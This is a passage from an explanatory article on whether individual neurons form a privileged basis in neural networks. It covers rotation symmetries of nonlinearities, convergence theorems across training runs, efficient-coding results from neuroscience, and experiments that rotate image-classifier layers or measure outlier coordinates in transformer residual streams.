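# Do individual neurons form a privileged basis in neural networks?

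## What it would mean for neurons to be special

An artificial neural network processes its input in stages, called layers. Each layer turns the list of numbers it receives into a new list, and each entry of the new list is the output of one *neuron*, or *unit*. Neurons form a privileged basis if those entries mean something individually. If instead a layer holds its information only in the list as a whole, some other set of axes would describe it just as well as the neurons do. The difference matters a lot for interpretability, the field that tries to work out how trained networks do what they do. As de Varda, D'Elia and colleagues (2026) point out in *Partially canonical axes in large language model representations*, if the axes are arbitrary, someone who studies a single neuron learns nothing that a random direction would not have shown. If the axes are not arbitrary, the common methods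 of comparing networks that ignore rotations discard real structure.

### Layers, axes and rotations

A layer with $n$ neurons produces $n$ numbers for each input. These form the layer's *activation vector*, a point in $n$-dimensional space. To compute each entry, the network multiplies each incoming number by a weight, adds the products and, in most layers, applies a fixed function called the nonlinearity to the sum. ReLU, a very common nonlinearity, keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. It works *elementwise*, meaning that it treats each neuron's sum separately. A convolutional network, used mostly for images, applies the same weights at every position in the image, and "neuron" here means the whole resulting channel.

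A *basis* is a set of axes for describing points in a space. The *native axes* are the ones a trained network comes with, one per neuron. A *rotation* replaces them with other axes at right angles to each other and preserves all distances between points. For example, if two neurons have activations 3 and 1, turning the axes by 45 degrees gives the same point coordinates 2.83 and −1.41. Each new coordinate mixes both activations, but the point's distance from the origin is still $\sqrt{10}$. A *permutation* only reorders the neurons, so (3, 1) becomes (1, 3) and the activations aren't mixed.

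The simplest case in which neurons are not special is a network with no nonlinearity at all. Brown, Vyas and Bansal (2023), in *On Privileged and Convergent Bases in Neural Network Representations*, use the two-layer version,

$$f(x) = W_2 W_1 x,$$

where $W_1$ and $W_2$ are the weight matrices and $W_1 x$ is the activation vector of the hidden layer, the one between input and output. Pick any rotation matrix $O$ and replace $W_1$ with $OW_1$. Every hidden activation changes. Now replace $W_2$ with $W_2O^{-1}$, which undoes the rotation, and the network computes

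$$W_2 O^{-1} O W_1 x = W_2 W_1 x,$$

the same function as before, for every input. Suppose the two hidden units originally copied two inputs, $x_1$ and $x_2$. After a 45-degree rotation one of them carries $(x_1+x_2)/\sqrt{2}$ and the other $(x_2-x_1)/\sqrt{2}$, and the second layer takes the mixture apart again. Someone who announces the discovery of an "$x_1$ neuron" in the first network has found out how the weights happen to be written down, and nothing about what the network computes. No hidden unit here has a meaning of its own.

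If there is a ReLU between the two layers, rotating the hidden sums before it and rotating back afterward generally changes the result. For example, ReLU turns hidden sums of (1, −1) into (1, 0). If the sums are first rotated by 45 degrees, they become (1.41, 0), which ReLU leaves unchanged, and rotating back gives (1, −1). The −1 survives because the rotated vector has no negative coordinates for ReLU to clip. Some transformations, such as permutations, can be undone after a ReLU without changing the result, but an arbitrary rotation cannot.

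### The definition of a privileged basis

Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) introduced the definition that most later work uses in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*. A basis is privileged when some aspect of a model's architecture, for example an activation function like ReLU, encourages features to align with the coordinate axes. A feature is, roughly, a property of the input that the network represents, such as the presence of a curve or a dog's snout.

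A year later, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, explained the idea of a privileged basis using an example that lacks one, word embeddings, which are lists of numbers that stand for words. If you apply a random invertible matrix $M$ to all the embeddings and $M^{-1}$ to the weights that follow, the model behaves identically, but the embeddings have entirely different coordinates. So there is no reason to expect coordinate 12 of a word embedding to mean anything in particular. You can still find meaningful directions, for instance by subtracting the vector for "man" from the vector for "woman", but they may point anywhere.

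A privileged basis gives features an incentive to line up with neurons, but they often don't. The same paper calls privilege only "a minimal condition for the question to even make sense", a caveat that later discussion sometimes omits. A layer can have a privileged basis without containing a single neuron that anyone can interpret.

The word "feature" also causes some trouble. Elhage and colleagues consider three definitions in *Toy Models* and write with one in mind, that a feature is a property of the input to which a sufficiently large network would reliably dedicate a neuron. They concede that this is slightly circular. The circularity is a bigger problem for the present question, because anyone who adopts the definition has already assumed that large enough networks have meaningful neurons and that these recur from one network to another.

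The architecture of a convolutional network privileges the channel axes, because an elementwise nonlinearity acts on the channels. In a transformer, the design behind most language models, the clearest case is the MLP neurons, which are the hidden units of the feed-forward blocks. Each block reads a vector, multiplies it by a matrix, applies an elementwise nonlinearity (usually a smoother relative of ReLU) and multiplies by a second matrix to write the result back.

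The blocks read from and write to the *residual stream*, a running vector to which every layer adds its output. No elementwise nonlinearity acts on it directly. Elhage and colleagues observed in the 2021 paper that one can therefore rotate the whole stream, along with every matrix that reads from it or writes to it, without changing the model's behaviour. The rotation changes the stream's coordinates but leaves each MLP neuron's activity the same. (Transformers also normalise the stream before each layer reads it, but rotation doesn't affect the change of scale, and one can absorb the rest of this step into the neighbouring weights.) The stream therefore has no privileged basis, and neither do the queries, keys and values that attention heads use to move information between words. The residual networks common in image recognition are different, because they apply nonlinearities to their stream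 or whenever a layer reads from it.

Training can also privilege some axes, beyond what the architecture implies. In *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023) report that residual coordinates are not arbitrary in practice. They tentatively attribute this to Adam, a standard training algorithm that rescales its updates separately for each coordinate. Below, "privileged" therefore covers axes that either the architecture or the training process treats differently from rotated ones.

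### Neurons that respond to several things

Many neurons are *polysemantic*, meaning they respond to several unrelated things. Polysemantic neurons are common in image models, and Elhage and colleagues found that neurons with only one feature seem to be rare in large language models. This doesn't by itself show that the neuron axes are meaningless.

Suppose each feature $i$ has a direction $W_i$ in activation space, and the activation vector is the sum $x_1W_1 + x_2W_2 + \cdots$, where $x_i$ is the strength of feature $i$. The representation is *basis-aligned* if each $W_i$ lies along its own axis, so that each feature has its own neuron. It is in *superposition* if there are more features than dimensions. The directions then cannot all be orthogonal, and some neurons must represent more than one feature.

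*Toy Models* shows this in a network small enough to draw, trained to compress five features of unequal importance into two dimensions and recover them through a ReLU. When the features were usually present, the network represented the two most important ones at right angles and dropped the other three. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, it kept four, as two pairs pointing in opposite directions. At 90% it kept all five, arranged as a pentagon. Neighbouring directions in a pentagon are 72 degrees apart, so reading off one feature while only its neighbour is active gives a false signal of about 0.31. A feature two places away gives about −0.81, which the ReLU sets to zero. This interference causes errors only when features are active, and sparse features are active too rarely for the errors to outweigh the benefit of representing more features. Larger spaces have room for far more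 features, because the number of almost perpendicular directions can grow exponentially with the number of dimensions.

Superposition is one explanation of polysemantic neurons, but neurons can be polysemantic without it. For example, two perpendicular features in a two-neuron layer can each lie at 45 degrees to the axes. Both neurons then respond to both features, but a rotation can align each feature with its own axis. Under superposition, no rotation can do this for every feature because there are more features than axes.

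Neither case shows that the native axes are arbitrary. De Varda and colleagues point out that a unit may code for several things at once and still be more selective for some information than a random mixture of all the units. The useful comparison is with a random direction. Most neurons would fall short of an ideal one-feature detector, but that tells us little about whether their axes are special.

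The dispute predates transformers. In the 1980s, when networks of simple units were gaining ground as models of the mind, Paul Smolensky wrote a chapter titled "Neural and Conceptual Interpretation of PDP Models" for *Parallel Distributed Processing* (1986). In *On the proper treatment of connectionism* (1988), he called the activities of single units "subsymbols". He argued that such a network typically uses many subsymbols to represent what a traditional model represents with one symbol, so concepts belong to a higher level of description than units do. Neuroscientists have had a parallel argument for decades, which de Varda and colleagues summarise. Some neurons respond to specific things, such as Hubel and Wiesel's orientation-tuned cells in the visual cortex (1968) and neurons in the human medial temporal lobe that fire for one particular person across different formats. But recordings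 from the frontal lobes of macaques show many neurons that respond to several task variables at once and change their tuning as the task changes. How specialised biological neurons are seems to depend on the brain region and the task.

### Four claims that often run together

Someone who says that neurons are special may mean any of these:

1. Rotating a layer's axes changes what the network can compute.
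2. Single units matter for performance, so that removing one makes the network worse.
3. Single units carry content that a person can recognise.
4. The same units recur when someone trains the network again from a different seed, the number that fixes a run's random choices.

The distinction between recognisable content and recurrence comes from de Varda and colleagues, who note that one can test for recurrence without any notion of meaning. If every training run produced a unit that responded to the same odd mixture of inputs, one that nobody has a name for, that unit would recur without having recognisable content.

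The other claims can also be true separately. A ReLU network with random weights is sensitive to rotation, though none of its units has learned anything. A unit that reliably responds to dog snouts has content, but if its outgoing weights are zero, removing it has no effect on the output. In the linear network from earlier, setting the hidden unit that copies $x_1$ to zero does damage even though no axis in that layer is special, and removing some other direction would do damage too. So *ablation*, which means removing a unit to measure the effect, supports a claim about the axes only if removing a neuron does more damage, or different damage, than removing a comparable random direction.

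Neurons have no natural order, so a test of whether they recur across training runs should ignore how they are numbered. If we renumber a layer's hidden units and move their incoming and outgoing weights with them, each unit still responds to the same inputs. The network also computes the same function, because an elementwise nonlinearity applies the same operation at every position. A layer of ten units has 3,628,800 such orderings. If unit 3 of one run behaves like unit 8 of another, both runs contain the same unit under different labels. Brown and colleagues therefore ask whether two networks are the same *up to permutation*, and a *convergent basis* is a set of axes that recurs in this sense.

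Units can matter a great deal and still not recur. Ask a network to pass two numbers, $x_1$ and $x_2$, through a hidden layer of four ReLU units. Any number $a$ equals $\text{ReLU}(a) - \text{ReLU}(-a)$, so one solution uses the units

$$\text{ReLU}(x_1),\quad \text{ReLU}(-x_1),\quad \text{ReLU}(x_2),\quad \text{ReLU}(-x_2),$$

and subtracts within each pair. A second solution does the same with $s = (x_1+x_2)/\sqrt{2}$ and $d = (x_2-x_1)/\sqrt{2}$ in place of $x_1$ and $x_2$, and its output weights turn $s$ and $d$ back into the original numbers. The two networks compute exactly the same function. Every unit matters in both: delete $\text{ReLU}(x_1)$ from the first and it outputs zero whenever $x_1$ is positive. Both are also sensitive to rotation, since rotating the four hidden sums at random almost always leaves kinks that no choice of output weights can cancel. Yet no relabelling turns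 the units of one network into those of the other.

Whether training real networks leads to different solutions in this way is an empirical question. Brown and colleagues conclude from experiments on image classifiers that the choice of basis does affect the solution a network learns, but that no single basis is required to reach the same accuracy.

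## What the mathematics of a layer allows

In the earlier ReLU example, rotating the hidden sums (1, −1) by 45 degrees gave (1.41, 0), and the reverse rotation could not turn this into the correct output, (1, 0). A second input shows that no other matrix can correct both outputs. ReLU turns the sums (0, −1) into (0, 0). The same rotation sends them to about (0.71, −0.71), which ReLU turns into (0.71, 0). A matrix that corrected both outputs would therefore have to send (0.71, 0) to (0, 0) and (1.41, 0) to (1, 0). But (1.41, 0) is twice (0.71, 0), so any matrix that sends one to zero also sends the other to zero.

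Swapping the two neurons causes no such problem. The sums (1, −1) become (−1, 1), ReLU gives (0, 1), and swapping back gives (1, 0), the same output as without the swap. Rescaling by positive numbers also works. If you triple the first sum and double the second, ReLU turns (3, −2) into (3, 0), and dividing by 3 and 2 gives (1, 0) again. Rescaling by a negative number fails, because flipping the sign of the first sum gives (−1, −1) and ReLU sets both to zero.

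### Which transformations pass through a nonlinearity

Godfrey, Brown and colleagues (2022), in *On the Symmetries of Deep Learning Models and their Internal Representations*, worked out the full list of harmless transformations for several nonlinearities. Write $z$ for a layer's *pre-activations*, the sums it computes before the nonlinearity $\sigma$. An invertible matrix $A$ passes through $\sigma$ if there is an invertible matrix $B$ such that

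$$\sigma(Az) = B\,\sigma(z) \quad \text{for every } z.$$

The next layer can then absorb the inverse of $B$ into its weights, and the network computes the same function as before.

| Nonlinearity | Matrices that pass through |
|---|---|
| None (a linear layer) | Every invertible matrix |
| Sigmoid, $e^x/(1+e^x)$ | Permutations only |
| ReLU | Permutations combined with positive rescaling of each neuron |
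| Leaky ReLU, which multiplies negative sums by a fixed slope | The same as ReLU, unless the slope is 1 |
| Gaussian bump | Permutations combined with sign flips |
| Power, $x^d$ with $d > 1$ | Permutations combined with any non-zero rescaling of each neuron |

Rotations by arbitrary angles appear only in the first row. Godfrey and colleagues also prove a general theorem, which *Scale Equivariant Graph Metanetworks* (2024) restates. If the nonlinearity is neither constant nor linear and is differentiable except at finitely many points, then, under a mild technical condition, every matrix that passes through it is a permutation combined with a separate rescaling of each neuron. The theorem covers practically every elementwise nonlinearity in use.

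The reason is easiest to see for ReLU. The function $\sigma(z)$ has a kink, a sudden change of slope, wherever one of the pre-activations passes through zero, and multiplying by $B$ afterward cannot move a kink. The function $\sigma(Az)$ has its kinks where an entry of $Az$ passes through zero. If $\sigma(Az) = B\sigma(z)$, the kinks are in the same places, so each entry of $Az$ must be a multiple of a single entry of $z$. This means $A$ can only reorder and rescale the entries of $z$. The multiples must be positive because ReLU$(-t)$ is not a multiple of ReLU$(t)$.

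One can also recover the neuron axes from the symmetries. The matrices that pass through ReLU are exactly the ones that map the set of positive axis rays to itself. If all of these matrices preserve some finite set of rays, then every ray in that set lies along a positive or negative axis. The diagonal ray through (1, 1) can't belong to such a set, because rescaling the first coordinate moves it to the rays through (2, 1), (3, 1) and so on, and the set would have to contain all of them.

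Godfrey and colleagues speculate from this that the symmetries may justify interpreting single neurons, but only in layers with certain nonlinearities. In their test, rotating the axes made units of an ordinary image classifier less interpretable, but did not have this effect on units of a version without ReLU at the same point.

This inference doesn't follow from the theorem alone. The theorem concerns rotations that one could build into the network without changing its output. A researcher can still record the activations of an intact network and describe them along rotated axes, and the theorem doesn't rule out that some of those axes are easier to interpret. If a layer holds features in superposition, some of the most interpretable directions will lie off the neuron axes.

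### What the symmetry leaves open

The symmetries don't always generate every weight setting that computes the same function. The two four-unit networks described earlier compute the same function, but no permutation or rescaling turns one into the other. The equation $\sigma(Az) = B\sigma(z)$ requires the whole activation vector to be recoverable, while the output layer only has to recover two particular combinations of it.

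The equation also has to hold for every $z$, including values that no real input produces. If two neurons' pre-activations always lie between 2 and 3, ReLU doesn't change them, and you could rotate the pair by 30 degrees in either direction without making any value negative. A related effect occurs when a layer's inputs occupy only a few of the available dimensions, because different weights can then produce nearly the same behaviour on those inputs. *Beyond Structural Symmetries* (Bürgin, Herbst and colleagues, 2026) studies this effect and shows that a network can have large families of approximately equivalent solutions even if its architecture has no exact symmetry. In an ordinary layer, where the neurons are interchangeable, the random initial weights determine which neuron comes to represent which feature.

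Weight decay, a common training penalty on the sum of squared weights, removes most of the freedom to rescale neurons. Multiplying a ReLU neuron's incoming weights by 10 and dividing its outgoing weights by 10 changes the penalty but not the network's function. Permutations and rotations don't change the sum of squares, so weight decay doesn't directly favor one over another.

To show that independent training runs must arrive at the same set of axes, one needs an argument that also involves the task.

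### When matching layers forces matching neurons

Yamins and Nayebi (2026) offer such an argument in *Contravariance Theory*. They work on comparing artificial networks with brains, and they start from an idea that Cao and Yamins proposed informally in 2024, that the harder a task is, the fewer ways there are to solve it and the more alike any two solutions will be.

Two networks A and B are *weakly aligned* at a layer if an invertible linear map plus a constant shift turns A's pre-activations into B's for every input. This map may mix the neurons freely. The networks are *strongly aligned* if the linear map only matches each neuron of A to a distinct neuron of B and rescales its pre-activation. Rotating the pre-activations preserves weak alignment but usually destroys strong alignment.

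The main theorem is that weak alignment at two adjacent layers forces strong alignment at the earlier one, provided that the neurons are *used*. For ReLU, a used neuron meets three conditions:

- the inputs take its pre-activation to both sides of zero;
- its outgoing weights are not all zero;
- at least part of the boundary where it switches on is its own, so that no other neuron switches at the same place.

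The proof tracks the kinks, the points where a function's slope changes abruptly. Let $z$ be A's pre-activations at the earlier layer, let $E$ be the map from A to B at that layer, and let $E'$ be the map at the next layer.

1. As long as no neuron's pre-activation changes sign, ReLU acts as a linear function, and so the next layer's pre-activations change at a constant slope.
2. Where neuron $j$ alone crosses zero, that slope jumps by an amount proportional to its outgoing weights. Since those weights aren't all zero, the next layer has a visible kink there.
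3. There are two routes from A's earlier layer to B's next layer. You can apply $E$ and then run B's layer, or run A's layer and then apply $E'$. Weak alignment at both layers means that the two routes give the same result.
4. The map $E'$ loses no information, so it can't flatten a kink, and because it is linear apart from a shift, it can't create one. Both routes therefore have kinks in exactly the same places.
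5. Along the first route, kinks occur only where one of B's neurons crosses zero. So the boundary $z_j = 0$ must coincide, at least over some patch, with the boundary of a neuron $i$ in B. The third condition for used neurons makes the partner unique.
6. Two linear functions (with shifts) that are zero along the same boundary are multiples of each other. Hence B's pre-activation $i$ equals $\alpha z_j$ for some non-zero $\alpha$.

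With two neurons, for example, A's kinks lie along the horizontal and vertical axes. If B's neurons were rotated by 45 degrees, its kinks would lie along the diagonals, and no linear map applied afterward could make the two patterns match.

The number $\alpha$ may be negative, in which case B's neuron is active exactly when A's is silent. This counts as a match in the theorem, though the two neurons' activations would look rather different. Yamins and Nayebi also prove a version for softplus, $\log(1+e^t)$, a smooth approximation of ReLU. Softplus has no kinks, so the proof uses the bump of curvature that each neuron contributes, and it has to exclude neurons whose contributions duplicate or cancel one another.

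To turn the theorem into a number, they define $m$ as the smallest number of used neurons with which any network of the same general design can solve the task to a given loss. If a layer of A has $d$ neurons and A reaches that loss, then

$$\text{share of A's neurons that match} \;\geq\; \frac{m}{d}.$$

Suppose the layer has 512 neurons. If the task requires 400, at least 78% of the layer's neurons have partners in B. If it requires 50, the bound falls below 10%. The actual share may be higher, since every used neuron has a partner when the theorem's assumptions hold.

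This still assumes that the networks are weakly aligned at both layers. A second theorem assumes weak alignment only at the last layer, and its proof works backward from there. When the two networks have matching pre-activations at a layer, each computes them as a weighted sum of ReLU or softplus functions from the layer before. If the sums are *minimal*, meaning that the contributions of their units are distinguishable, there is in general only one way to produce those pre-activations. The units in the earlier layer must then match, and the argument repeats one layer further back. Yamins and Nayebi call this "zippering".

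There are exceptions, such as networks with several non-trivial layers that together leave their input unchanged. The paper shows that in minimal networks these cases have zero volume in the space of all weights. It notes that training doesn't pick weights uniformly and might in principle favour the exceptions, but finds no particular reason to think so. In transformers, the argument gives neuron-level matches for MLP neurons but only weak alignment for the residual stream, which is consistent with the stream having no nonlinearity.

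The manuscript is from August 2026. Its authors credit ChatGPT-5.5-Pro with key steps of the zippering proofs and say they verified all the final proofs themselves.

### Spare units and near misses

The theorems are strongest for narrow networks that produce exactly the same outputs on demanding tasks. It is less clear how much they imply for a wide network with spare units.

The four-unit networks are consistent with the bound, even though their pre-activations are weakly aligned and their outputs are identical. Their units come in opposite pairs such as ReLU$(x_1)$ and ReLU$(-x_1)$. Both members of a pair switch at the same place, and the kinks cancel when the output layer subtracts one from the other. The task is to copy two numbers, which requires no nonlinearity. On any bounded range of inputs, $m$ is zero, so the bound imposes no constraint.

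A unit can also be spare because its outgoing weights are zero, because its pre-activation never crosses zero, or because it duplicates another unit. Yamins and Nayebi leave such units out of the count, so a set of duplicates counts as one neuron. Network A may therefore contain four copies of a neuron that B contains once. Pairing off all the neurons of the two networks would then leave three of A's copies without a partner, even though every kind of used neuron appears in both.

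Real networks are never exactly aligned, so the practical weight rests on an approximate version of the first theorem. Let $\omega$ and $\omega'$ be the errors in weak alignment at the two layers, and let $\lVert W\rVert$ measure the size of B's weights between them. The share of neurons that match to within a chosen tolerance is at least

$$\frac{m}{d} - \frac{(\lVert W\rVert\,\omega + \omega')^2}{\kappa^2 d}.$$

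The bound's usefulness depends on $\kappa$, a positive constant that varies with the tolerance and the networks considered. If $\kappa$ is small, even tiny errors make the bound useless. The proof shows that $\kappa$ exists but doesn't give its value, and the paper leaves calculating it to future work.

It is easy to construct a case where $\kappa$ has to be small. Suppose two networks, A and B, approximate $x_1^2 + x_2^2$ for points within distance 1 of the origin. A ReLU layer can approximate $x_1^2$ by joining points on the curve with straight lines, using one unit for each kink. If the kinks are 0.1 apart, the error is at most 0.0025. A does this for $x_1$ and $x_2$ and adds the results. B does the same for the rotated coordinates $s = (x_1+x_2)/\sqrt{2}$ and $d = (x_2-x_1)/\sqrt{2}$. Since $s^2 + d^2 = x_1^2 + x_2^2$, both networks approximate the same function, and their outputs differ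 by at most 0.005. Each network has 38 kinks, all of them used, but every boundary in B lies at 45 degrees to every boundary in A. Doubling the number of units makes the outputs agree about four times as closely but leaves the angle at 45 degrees.

The exact theorem doesn't apply here, because the outputs differ slightly. The example also favours the sceptic, since its target function has no preferred directions and most real tasks presumably have some. But it shows that extra width can shrink the difference in outputs between networks with different axes, and that a network can use many units for a task that doesn't determine their directions.

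Errors also grow on the way back through the layers. In the approximate zippering theorem, the share of units in layer $r$ that match with accuracy at least $\theta$ is at least

$$1 - \frac{e^2\, L_r^2 L_{r+1}^2 \cdots L_{s-1}^2}{(1-\theta)^2\, d_r},$$

where $e$ is the error at the last layer $s$, $d_r$ is the width of layer $r$, and each $L$ bounds how much an error can grow over one backward step. Suppose that $e$ is 0.1, $\theta$ is 0.9, every layer has 512 units and every $L$ is 2. One layer back, at least 99% of the units match. Five layers back, the formula gives −1, which is no guarantee at all.

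Yamins and Nayebi expect that $m/d$ is often moderate or high in practice. They note that the layers of common image networks are modest in width compared with the variety of images they classify, and that larger language models keep reaching lower loss, which suggests that the extra capacity is useful. This is a reasonable guess, but better results from a wider network don't show that every network with the same loss would need all those units. They propose testing this by compressing layers, pruning them or retraining at restricted width, but report no such measurements.

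Godfrey and colleagues found that permutation and rescaling account for much, but not all, of the difference between training runs of an image classifier.

### When efficient coding fixes what a neuron responds to

Another body of theory comes from neuroscience. Biological neurons cannot fire at a negative rate, and firing uses energy. In *Disentanglement with Biological Constraints*, Whittington, Dorrell and colleagues (2022) prove that these two facts can be enough to make each neuron respond to a single factor of the task.

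The first theorem applies to factors that are independent of one another, each with mean zero, the same variance $\sigma^2$ and a range from $-a$ to $a$. Each neuron's activity is a weighted sum of the factors plus a constant bias. The activity must never be negative, and the total variance over all neurons is fixed, so the network cannot save energy by reducing all activity to zero. Among codes that meet these conditions, those with the lowest average squared activity have at most one factor per neuron.

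An example with two neurons shows why. If each neuron carries one factor, each needs a bias of $a$ to stay non-negative. A neuron's average energy is its variance plus its squared bias, so the pair uses $2\sigma^2 + 2a^2$. Suppose we rotate the code so that the neurons carry $0.8e_1 - 0.6e_2$ and $0.6e_1 + 0.8e_2$. The variance stays the same, but because the factors are independent, their worst cases sometimes coincide, and each neuron now needs a bias of $1.4a$. The energy rises to $2\sigma^2 + 3.92a^2$. If activity could be negative, neither code would need a bias and both would use $2\sigma^2$, so the energy penalty singles out the neuron axes only when combined with non-negativity. Non-negativity alone isn't enough either, because a large enough bias makes any rotated code non-negative.

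The second theorem covers a network that receives only a linear mixture of the factors and must reconstruct that mixture exactly. Its conditions are stricter. The mixture must keep the factors at right angles, the size of the read-out weights is fixed, and each neuron's activity must again be linear in the factors. Whittington and colleagues later corrected this theorem because the published version omitted some of these assumptions and is false without them. In simulations, they trained small linear networks on mixtures of six factors and got one-factor neurons only when they imposed all of their constraints together. Deep ReLU networks behaved similarly on linear data, but with nonlinear inputs, only the later layers separated the factors.

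Factors do not have to be independent for a network to represent them in separate neurons; a weaker condition is enough. *Range, not Independence, Drives Modularity in Biologically Inspired Representations* (Dorrell, Hsu and colleagues, 2024) gives the exact condition for a linear network that reconstructs its factors with non-negative activity and minimal energy. This condition depends mainly on whether the factors reach their extremes together.

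Suppose two factors are uncorrelated and each ranges from −1 to 1. The best code gives each factor its own neuron if the smallest convex region containing all the data encloses the circle of radius 1 around the origin. Data that fill the whole square meet this condition. If the corner near (−1, −1) is missing, so that the sum of the two factors never falls below −1.3, part of the circle lies outside the region and the best code mixes the factors. A neuron that carries the sum then needs a bias of only 1.3, and $1.3^2 = 1.69$ is less than the $1^2 + 1^2 = 2$ for two separate neurons. For factors that are correlated or have different ranges, an ellipse replaces the circle. Dorrell and colleagues constructed a dataset in which removing a single point switched the best code from one-factor neurons to mixed ones. So under this theory, the same architecture with the same penalties can produce either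 kind of neuron, depending on a few extreme inputs.

*Convex Efficient Coding* (Dorrell, Latham and Whittington, 2026) extends the exact condition to factors that the network receives as any linear mixture from which they can be recovered. The ellipse then also depends on the mixture, because the penalty on weights pulls the encodings of overlapping factors together. This can make the best code mix factors it would otherwise separate, or the reverse.

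The second result concerns rotations that keep every pattern in a set of non-negative activity patterns non-negative. If the only such rotations are permutations, then every equally good code with the same similarities between patterns contains the same neurons, possibly in a different order.

Suppose that for each neuron, some input activates it alone. A rotation that keeps these activity patterns non-negative can have no negative entries, and the only such rotations are permutations, which just reorder the neurons. If two neurons always fire together in similar proportions, their axes can be rotated without making any activity negative, so their tuning is not unique. *Convex Efficient Coding* gives a more general sufficient condition for unique tuning, which again requires the activity patterns to surround an ellipse, and conjectures that this condition is also necessary. In the paper's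 examples, two neurons that respond to well-separated places have unique tuning, while two that respond to heavily overlapping places can be rotated into a different pair.

These results determine what the neurons respond to, but not how many respond to each factor. Whittington and colleagues point out that four copies of a neuron, each with half the activity and half the read-out weight, incur exactly the same penalty as one. The results also assume at least as many neurons as factors, which excludes superposition. They describe the code with the lowest penalty, which training may not find.

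The biggest difficulty in applying these results to ordinary networks is that they assume an energy cost on activity. ReLU makes activity non-negative and weight decay penalises large weights, but standard training usually has no penalty on activity. In the linear model of *Range, not Independence*, the activity cost is the only part that favours one-factor neurons. An engineer who added such a penalty would have some reason to expect one-factor neurons, at least where the factors range independently and the layer is roughly linear in them. The theory provides no such reason for a network trained in the usual way.

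## Rotating a layer and training again

An arbitrary rotation doesn't commute with a ReLU, but if someone rotates a layer of a trained network, the later layers might still learn to use the rotated activations in another way and reach the same accuracy. Experiments have given opposite answers for the ReLU layers of an image classifier and the residual stream of a transformer.

### Rotating an image classifier

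Brown and colleagues began with a Myrtle-CNN, a small convolutional network, which they had trained to 92% accuracy on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes. They then worked through the network layer by layer:

1. Multiply the first layer's pre-activations by a random orthogonal matrix, so that each neuron's sum becomes a random mixture of all the sums.
2. Freeze the rotated layer, so that training can no longer change it, and retrain all the later layers on the same images.
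3. Rotate the second layer in the same way, freeze the first two layers and retrain the rest.
4. Continue in this way through the network.

Even after retraining, the error was substantially higher, and it rose further as more layers went through the procedure. For comparison, Brown and colleagues gave the first few layers random weights, drawn as at the start of training, and trained only the later layers. Their curves show that the resulting errors were about as large as those from the rotated layers, but don't give a precise figure for the gap.

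In a second version of the experiment, they rotated and froze only one layer at a time. The error again rose significantly, and it rose more for deeper layers. The increase in error in the first version therefore doesn't come only from accumulated rotations.

The first few layers tolerated rotation better than the rest, but their axes aren't necessarily arbitrary. Brown and colleagues mention earlier work in which random features could replace the early layers of a vision network with little loss in performance, so those layers may just be easy to do without.

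The comparison with random weights is more informative than it may look, because a rotation keeps a lot of what a layer has learned. If the layer's weight matrix is $W$ and the rotation is $O$, then

$$(OW)^\top (OW) = W^\top O^\top O W = W^\top W.$$

The rotation preserves the distances between pre-activation vectors. The rotated layer still responds to the same directions in its input, with the same strength, and a linear read-out of the pre-activations would lose no information. The rotation changes only where the ReLU sets values to zero. So in this network, most of the advantage of trained layers over random ones depended on how the learned directions lined up with the neurons.

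Why the alignment helped is less clear. A random rotation is equally likely to make a neuron's value positive or negative, so the rotated neurons will be active half the time on average. If each trained neuron was active for only a few images, some of the damage could come from losing this sparse activity rather than any particular feature, and the experiment doesn't separate the two effects.

The experiment also doesn't show that the native basis is the only good one. Almost all random rotations are unrelated to the task, so the failure of one is no more evidence against other good bases than the failure of random weights is against other good weights. The experiment doesn't show that a person could interpret the native neurons either.

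### Outlier coordinates in a transformer

Brown and colleagues describe their experiment as a complement to an earlier one on transformers, *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*. The earlier work was prompted by Tim Dettmers's finding that in large transformers, some residual coordinates reach values up to 20 times larger than any other coordinate. This was puzzling because one can rotate the whole residual stream without changing what the model computes, so there seemed to be no reason for large values to line up with the coordinate axes.

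If the axes were arbitrary, a strong feature would spread across all $d$ coordinates of the stream, contributing about $1/\sqrt{d}$ of its magnitude to each. With 1,280 coordinates, a feature of magnitude 36 would add about 1 to a typical coordinate.

Elhage and colleagues looked for outliers in a 200-million-parameter transformer with 1,280 residual coordinates. They ran it on 128 sequences of 1,024 tokens (words and word fragments) and counted every coordinate whose absolute value ever exceeded 6. A typical layer had 20 to 60 of these outliers, about 2% to 5% of its coordinates.

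The threshold of 6 is somewhat arbitrary, so they also used *kurtosis*, a measure of how heavy the tails of a distribution are. For a single activation vector with coordinates $x_1, \dots, x_d$ and average $\bar{x}$, it is

$$\text{kurtosis} = \frac{\frac{1}{d}\sum_i (x_i-\bar{x})^4}{\left(\frac{1}{d}\sum_i (x_i-\bar{x})^2\right)^2}.$$

The sums run over the coordinates of one vector, not over many inputs. The fourth power makes the measure very sensitive to a few large coordinates.

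Without a privileged basis, we should expect a kurtosis of 3. The argument goes like this:

1. If the axes have no special role, each feature points in a random direction relative to them.
2. One can generate a random direction by drawing every coordinate independently from the same Gaussian distribution and then rescaling the whole vector. This works because a cloud of such points looks the same from every angle.
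3. So the coordinates of each feature look like a set of Gaussian draws. An activation vector is a weighted sum of features, and a weighted sum of Gaussian variables is also Gaussian.
4. A Gaussian distribution has a kurtosis of 3. A single vector gives only a noisy estimate, so one averages over many tokens.

For example, suppose 1,279 coordinates are draws from a Gaussian with standard deviation 1, and the last coordinate is 20. The kurtosis is then about 74. After a random rotation, the outlier contributes only about 0.56 to a typical coordinate, and the kurtosis falls to about 3.

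A kurtosis well above 3 indicates a privileged basis, but a kurtosis of 3 doesn't rule one out. The kurtosis would also be 3 if each axis carried its own feature and the strengths of those features followed a Gaussian distribution. Elhage and colleagues think this is unlikely because they expect many features to be sparse. The kurtosis test also detects only structure tied to the coordinate axes, so it would miss, for example, the structure that Guda (2026) describes around the direction of the token a model is about to predict.

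In the 200-million-parameter model, the kurtosis was far above 3. It dropped to almost exactly 3 when Elhage and colleagues applied a random rotation to the same recorded activations, so the heavy tails depended on the native axes.

### Looking for the cause

The first suspect was LayerNorm, the step that normalises the stream before each layer reads it. LayerNorm depends on the axes in two ways. It subtracts the average of the coordinates, which removes the part of the vector that lies along $(1, 1, \dots, 1)$, and it then multiplies each coordinate by its own learned scale. Elhage and colleagues trained a model with a version that does neither:

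$$x_i \;\mapsto\; \alpha\,\frac{x_i}{\text{RMS}(x)}, \qquad \text{RMS}(x) = \sqrt{\frac{1}{d}\sum_i x_i^2}.$$

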